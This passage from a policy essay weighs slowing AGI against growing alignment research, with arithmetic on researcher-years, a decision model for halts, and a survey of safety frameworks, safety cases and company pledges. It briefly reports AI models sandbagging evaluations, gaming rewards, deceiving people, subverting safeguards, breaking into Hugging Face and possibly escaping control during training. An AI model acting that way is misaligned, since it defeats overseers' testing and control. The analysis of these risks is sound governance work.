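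*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes principles for a law and describes what Anthropic had done in the meantime. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of people to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capability work. It was thus adding people to safety work while slowing capability work, partly by moving people from one to the other.

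Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account of the essay, reports that general releases of new frontier models were also on hold until Anthropic got better at detecting misuse. A new model that advances the frontier may not help with research on later models for its first 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to make this waiting period 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it. He also wants regulators to block models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety, but he didn't specify the levels.

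Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. But six weeks is only between a ninth and a seventeenth of the year or two he had asked for in September. Freedom Bunker notes that Google, meanwhile, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, so one company's restraint had evidently not stopped the others.

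Critics attacked the November plan from both sides. Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control and said that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to impose one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In December, Zvi objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* to Amodei's assumption that competent management and moderate caution can make the risk very small. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will lead its competitors to improve theirs, but Zvi replied that a company at the front of the race also pulls them towards superintelligence. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether Anthropic's practices are good enough, which depends on how hard it is to make AI friendly.

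### How fast safety research can grow

Adding people can begin with a single donor and a single researcher, which is a great practical advantage. But a field can't grow sixtyfold quickly, because new researchers need training, and the experienced people who train them have less time for their own work.

Suppose the 50 friendliness researchers in the two-project model can double their number every two years. In the easy case, the field reaches the 100 people it needs after two years and finishes about seven months late. In the hard case, it takes about 12 years to reach the 3,000 people it needs. By then it has done only about 8,500 of the 90,000 researcher-years of work, and if it stops growing there, it finishes in year 39, nine years after AGI. So a limit on growth hardly matters if friendliness is easy, but if it's hard, the limit requires slowing AGI or adding still more people.

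There may not be enough suitable people either. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. If good alignment researchers need similar skills, the hard case would require a large share of them. At the 2013 MIRI meeting, Muehlhauser wanted to attract the smartest people in the world, while Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best mix of skills for the job. Transfers like Anthropic's may be a quicker source of researchers, since people who build AI systems already know a lot about them.

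If AGI is close, someone who believes that safety research is expanding quickly has more reason to want a short delay. Suppose AGI were three years away. A field that started with 50 people and doubled every two years would do about 264 researcher-years of work before it arrived. Two more years would raise the total to about 672, adding roughly 400 researcher-years, compared with 100 if the field had stayed at 50 people.

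### Who has to agree to a slowdown

A slowdown can last only as long as its participants' lead over everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Amodei similarly puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months at most.

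The value of these delays depends on who works on friendliness during them. The table below applies the delays to the two-project model, just before AGI arrives in year 30. It counts "a couple of years" as two and assumes that a worldwide halt lasts 30 years.

| Who stops | Length of the halt | Researcher-years done by 50 people | Researcher-years done if 1,000 AGI researchers join them |
|---|---|---|---|
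| The United States | 6 months | 25 | 525 |
| The United States and China | 2 years | 100 | 2,100 |
| Every country | 30 years | 1,500 | 31,500 |

In the easy case, 1,500 researcher-years of work remain. The 50 researchers would need the whole 30 years to do it alone, but a two-year halt by the two leading countries is enough if the idle AGI researchers help. In the hard case, 88,500 researcher-years remain, and even a 30-year halt with everyone's help is not enough. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the second policy, because they assume that AGI researchers are immediately good at friendliness work and that none of the work needs more advanced systems.

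So the halts that are easiest to agree on are useful mainly when making AI friendly is a smaller problem than building general intelligence and is nearly solved. If it's a much larger problem, the short pauses that companies have tried aren't enough, and almost every country would have to take part in slowing AGI for longer than most treaties have had to last.

America and China could in principle agree to slow down. Grace points out that if America would slow down if it weren't for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both do so. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards an incident hotline with China, but a hotline helps governments manage accidents and doesn't require either side to slow down.

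### Where the premise doesn't decide the matter

Measuring the difficulty ratio wouldn't change many people's choice of policy, because their objections to slowing or regulating AI don't depend on friendliness being the easier problem. Goertzel rejected slowing mainly because he thought nobody would voluntarily halt technological progress, and because people would die of diseases that an AGI could have helped cure. Amodei objects to a complete stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, opposes Amodei's law because he thinks it gives regulators too much power and protects the largest companies from competition.

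Slowing has supporters of the same kind. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wants governments to regulate AI companies because he distrusts an industry that chases market share and investors' money and doesn't want the leading company to set the rules. Scher and colleagues note that a halt would also give governments time to address mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. They think these problems would take years to deal with even if someone solved alignment quickly. Amodei adds that the public needs time to decide how society should use AI.

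For these people, the simplicity premise removes at most one of several reasons. But an American who cares mostly about beating China still can't ignore the premise, because nobody wins if an AGI's owner can't control it. In Grace's game, such a person should want to build first if disaster is unlikely, but to find a way for both sides to wait if it is likely.

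## Step 7: Decide while the difficulty is unknown

Donors, companies and governments have to choose a policy before anybody knows how hard it is to make AI friendly. Some people assume the worst, while others would carry on for now and stop if bad evidence turns up. Either approach can go wrong, and simple arithmetic shows when.

### The argument from caution

When the LessWrong participant called it conservative to assume that AGI is easy and friendliness hard, they were proposing a rule for making decisions. Engineers follow a similar rule when they build a bridge to carry several times the load they expect, because they would rather waste some steel than have people die in a collapse. The same reasoning supports slowing AGI only if an unnecessary slowdown would do less harm than failing to slow down when it was necessary.

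Continuing when we should have slowed down could kill everyone, and nobody could undo it. The harm from slowing down unnecessarily is easier to overlook, because it mostly consists of delayed benefits. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly eight billion. If a friendly AGI could prevent every one of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a 13-year delay would lead to about 800 million preventable deaths, a tenth as many as extinction would cause. If it could prevent one death in ten, the delay would have to last more than 130 years to lead to that many. People who also care about future generations will think delay matters even less by comparison, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

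A delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers that an AGI might reduce, which is why Bostrom once wanted superintelligence early. If these dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of destroying civilisation, the risk over a 30-year halt is about 3%. If the chance is 1% a year, the risk is 26%, which would be a strong reason to avoid a long halt. But AI can add to these dangers too. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI expects some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from abilities that it monitors as dangerous, including those in biology and cybersecurity, so slowing AI would delay both the benefits and the dangers.

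Slowing AGI may hinder friendliness research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warns that excessive caution could leave the most safety-conscious researchers working only with systems far behind the frontier. Slowing may also let an authoritarian state build AGI first, which is one of Amodei's objections to a complete stop.

The argument from caution seems right about a short delay, which would do far less harm than extinction on almost any of these assumptions. But caution about other unknowns can count against a halt. A cautious person could assume that any halt will fail because somebody will cheat. And if friendliness is as difficult as in the hard case of the two-project model, 50 people would need 1,800 years to finish the work, so a halt would look hopeless even if nobody cheated. Somebody who assumes the worst about everything will find nothing worth trying, so we need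 to consider how likely each outcome is as well as how bad it would be.

### A decision problem with invented numbers

Suppose a government can either add people to friendliness work, or add people and also try to bring about a halt in AGI work. A good outcome without any delay is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. The choice depends on four numbers:

- *p* is the chance that adding people is enough.
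- *q* is the chance that an attempted halt holds long enough for researchers to finish the friendliness work.
- *c* is the loss from the delay if the halt holds.
- *k* is the harm done by an attempt that fails.

Adding people alone is worth *p*. If the government also tries for a halt and the halt holds, the result is worth 1 − *c*. If the halt fails, the world is back to relying on the extra people but has suffered the harm of the attempt, so the result is worth *p* − *k*. On average, trying is therefore worth *q*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *q*)(*p* − *k*). This is more than *p* when

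*q*(1 − *c* − *p*) > (1 − *q*)*k*.

The left side is the average gain from a halt that holds, and the right side is the average harm from one that doesn't.

If *c* is 0.1, *q* is 0.2 and *k* is 0.05, trying for a halt is worthwhile when *p* is below 0.7. So a person who thinks adding people has a 60% chance of being enough should support trying, even though the attempt has an 80% chance of failing. Trying raises the value from 0.1 to 0.22 if *p* is 0.1, and from 0.5 to 0.54 if *p* is 0.5, but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.86 if *p* is 0.9.

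The next table keeps *c* at 0.1 and shows how low *p* has to be for the attempt to be worthwhile.

| Chance that the halt holds (*q*) | Failure does little harm (*k* = 0.01) | Failure does some harm (*k* = 0.05) | Failure does more harm (*k* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 0.71 | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |
| 0.1 | below 0.81 | below 0.45 | never worthwhile |
| 0.2 | below 0.86 | below 0.70 | below 0.50 |
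| 0.5 | below 0.89 | below 0.85 | below 0.80 |

Disagreements about politics can matter as much as disagreements about the simplicity premise. With *q* at 0.2 and *k* at 0.05, someone who puts *p* at 0.3 and someone who puts it at 0.6 should both support the attempt. But two people who agree that *p* is 0.6 should vote differently if one puts *q* at 0.2 and the other puts it at 0.1. Raising *c*, the loss from delay, from 0.1 to 0.3 also lowers the threshold for *p* from 0.7 to 0.5.

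Many arguments about slowing AGI are about *k*, though people rarely give a figure for it. A failed attempt could do harm by stopping only the careful developers, or by using up political goodwill that a better plan would need later. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that premature regulation could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. But Grace has argued that an attempt that fails after a year may still give researchers a useful extra year, in which case *k* could be negative. If *k* is −0.02, trying is worthwhile whenever *p* is below 0.98.

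The four numbers also depend on one another. If friendliness is harder, adding people is less likely to be enough, but a halt also has to last longer, so it is less likely to hold. Suppose that in a very hard case *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.05. Attempting a halt then loses 0.0075, though a slightly less harmful failure would turn that into a gain. In a moderately hard case, with *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.2, attempting one gains 0.04. In an easy case, where *p* is 0.9 and a short halt would do, *q* might be 0.5, and the attempt loses 0.025. The case for attempting a halt may therefore be strongest when friendliness is moderately hard, which people who argue from the worst case tend to miss.

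### What it is worth to wait

Many people would rather find out how hard friendliness is before they decide. Suppose they think *p* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, with the other numbers unchanged from the start. Trying for a halt at once loses 0.04 if friendliness is easy and gains 0.12 if it is hard, which averages to a gain of 0.04. If they could learn the answer first, they would try only in the hard case, and the average gain would be 0.06. So the evidence is worth 0.02 if it is reliable and arrives without delay.

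That advantage is easy to lose. While people wait, chips get cheaper and AI companies get richer, so a halt may become harder to enforce. If waiting reduces *q* from 0.2 to 0.15, acting at once would have been slightly better. The evidence can also be wrong. If tests recognise the hard case only two times in three, testing first gains nothing, even if the tests take no time and never produce a false alarm.

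Acting on evidence takes time as well. Zvi argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that if AI improves exponentially, people who respond only to effects they can already observe will inevitably respond too late. For example, if a danger doubles every four months and a law takes a year to pass, the danger will be eight times as great when the law takes effect as when legislators first noticed it. To keep the danger at a level they consider acceptable, they would have to start when it is an eighth of that level, and many people will see nothing wrong at that point.

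### Watching how the research goes

Anthropic has said since 2023 that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and it divides this range into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but enough focused scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

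Anthropic gives itself a different job in each scenario. If safety is easy, it expects its research mainly to bring the benefits of AI sooner and reduce ordinary harms. If safety is moderately hard, it hopes some of its techniques will work. If safety is impossible, its job is to collect proof of that and warn the world. It also mentions a near-pessimistic scenario, in which people might both put their collective effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

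We can judge the difficulty by whether safety techniques keep working on more capable systems. Anthropic admits that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs may be "sudden and hard to spot". It concludes that people should act as if they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have enough evidence that they aren't. This repeats the argument from caution but adds a condition for dropping it.

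That evidence is hard to get safely. Anthropic thinks many serious problems may arise only in systems near human level, so it builds frontier models to study those problems. If safety is easy or moderately hard, this is a reasonable way to learn. But if safety is close to impossible, which is the most important case to detect, each new model brings people nearer to the catastrophe they are trying to predict.

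In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what should happen if the US government brought AGI development into a single project under its control, without taking a position on whether it should. She recommends that one of the project's main priorities be to continually assess how hard alignment is and whether the project is on track to solve it before smarter-than-human AI arrives. She also recommends that the project's leaders keep the option of giving up a rapid race to AGI.

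She also suggests that alignment is probably harder if researchers struggle to stop models from gaming their rewards, deceiving people or giving in to prompts designed to defeat their safeguards, and probably easier if they find remedies that keep working reliably as models grow. Tracking these remedies over several generations of models would help narrow estimates of the difficulty ratio. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

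Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) grew by a set factor. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's framework at the time required tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, those rules would require six, three and two rounds of tests respectively.

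She wants staff to report a capability well before it becomes dangerous enough to require a pause. That buffer helps if capability rises smoothly, but if it jumps past both the reporting level and the pause level between two tests, the warning arrives only when a pause is already needed. She acknowledges that a model could also escape human control during training, before anyone has finished testing it. For emergencies, she proposes a channel like the one that US intelligence agencies set up in 1959, which in its first year cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A fast channel helps only if leaders are willing to stop, and a government that started the project to beat its rivals may not be willing.

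### Promises to stop at a threshold

Karnofsky thinks a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades, which is too long to wait. He recommends that companies adopt rough rules early and keep revising them. Many of these are "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to have certain safeguards in place, or to stop, if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. He compares them to the first version of a product, which a company releases unpolished in order to find its faults.

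METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and companies soon took it up. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with such policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. OpenAI won't deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Only the rule for "Critical" capabilities covers harm that an AGI might do inside the company.

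These promises rely on tests that show what a model can do. The tests may miss an ability, especially if the model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI lists such underperformance as a possible risk that it is still learning to evaluate. Companies may also discover a danger in some other way before the tests reveal it. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI reported that its Astra models might have a Critical level of ability in cybersecurity, and that many training and testing jobs were on hold until they met a stricter security standard.

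A company can also change the promise. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet its safety standards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

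Stopping therefore came to depend on the race as well as on the safeguards. The change addresses the worry that only careful companies would stop. But leads are small in a close race, so the promise to stop is weakest when developers are most tempted to cut corners. OpenAI reserved a similar freedom in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so doesn't raise the overall level of risk.

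Anthropic did slow down later in 2026, without the old pledge and with rivals only months away. So a company may stop without having promised to. But without a pledge, outsiders can't plan on it, and a rival deciding whether to wait has less reason to expect Anthropic to wait too.

### Requiring an argument before training continues

Under a threshold policy, developers carry on until a test result gives them a reason to stop. A safety case instead requires them to stop unless they can justify continuing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts: the objectives a system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence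 for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

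The documentation would cover how developers train the model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives details such as tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and setting limits beyond which training can't go ahead. It notes that the guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training. According to 卜, in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, somebody outside the training team would have to write a dissent looking for flaws in the argument. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would have a veto. If nobody answered a priority alarm in time, the training run would pause automatically, and a newly discovered flaw in the argument would trigger a plan to pause every run that depended on that argument.

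This rule is better when nobody knows how hard friendliness is, because it treats ignorance as a reason to stop. But it works only if reviewers can recognise a bad argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that developers of current systems could argue that a system isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That argument no longer holds once a system is capable enough, and developers then need evidence that it is well aligned or that they can control it. If friendliness research is far behind by then, an honest reviewer has to refuse every run, so requiring a safety case halts development for an unknown length of time.

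A dishonest or hurried reviewer may instead accept an argument that lists the known dangers and answers each one. Such a list can miss dangers that nobody has found yet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how employees used a model built for long tasks and saw it fail in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. It could do this because the failures were survivable. A safety case written before the trial would have omitted them, and with an AGI there might be no chance to correct the omission.

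In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but that even all of them together wouldn't make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He would treat any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard prevented it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. People would then investigate attempts before one succeeded.

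By November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases and required a safety review before employees could use a research model, and another before its public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. The company also gave four outside organisations access to help check its claims. One of them, Apollo Research, is to examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' safeguards and whether anyone could detect them planning it. Zvi objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the access falls short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

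OpenAI extended the principle to the whole industry on 30 November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, and to raise each limit only when they have shown that their safeguards are sufficient. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity alone could show capability gains late, because further training may make a model much better at acting in the world without making it much better at predicting text.

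OpenAI argues that common standards would let a developer be careful without falling behind rivals. In the decision problem, that would lower *k*, the harm done by a failed attempt to stop, and probably raise *q*, the chance that a halt holds. Both changes make a halt worth trying even if adding people would probably be enough. But a voluntary standard doesn't restrain a developer who never signed it, and La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA* points out that OpenAI didn't propose a law or compulsory government checks, whereas Amodei wants binding rules.
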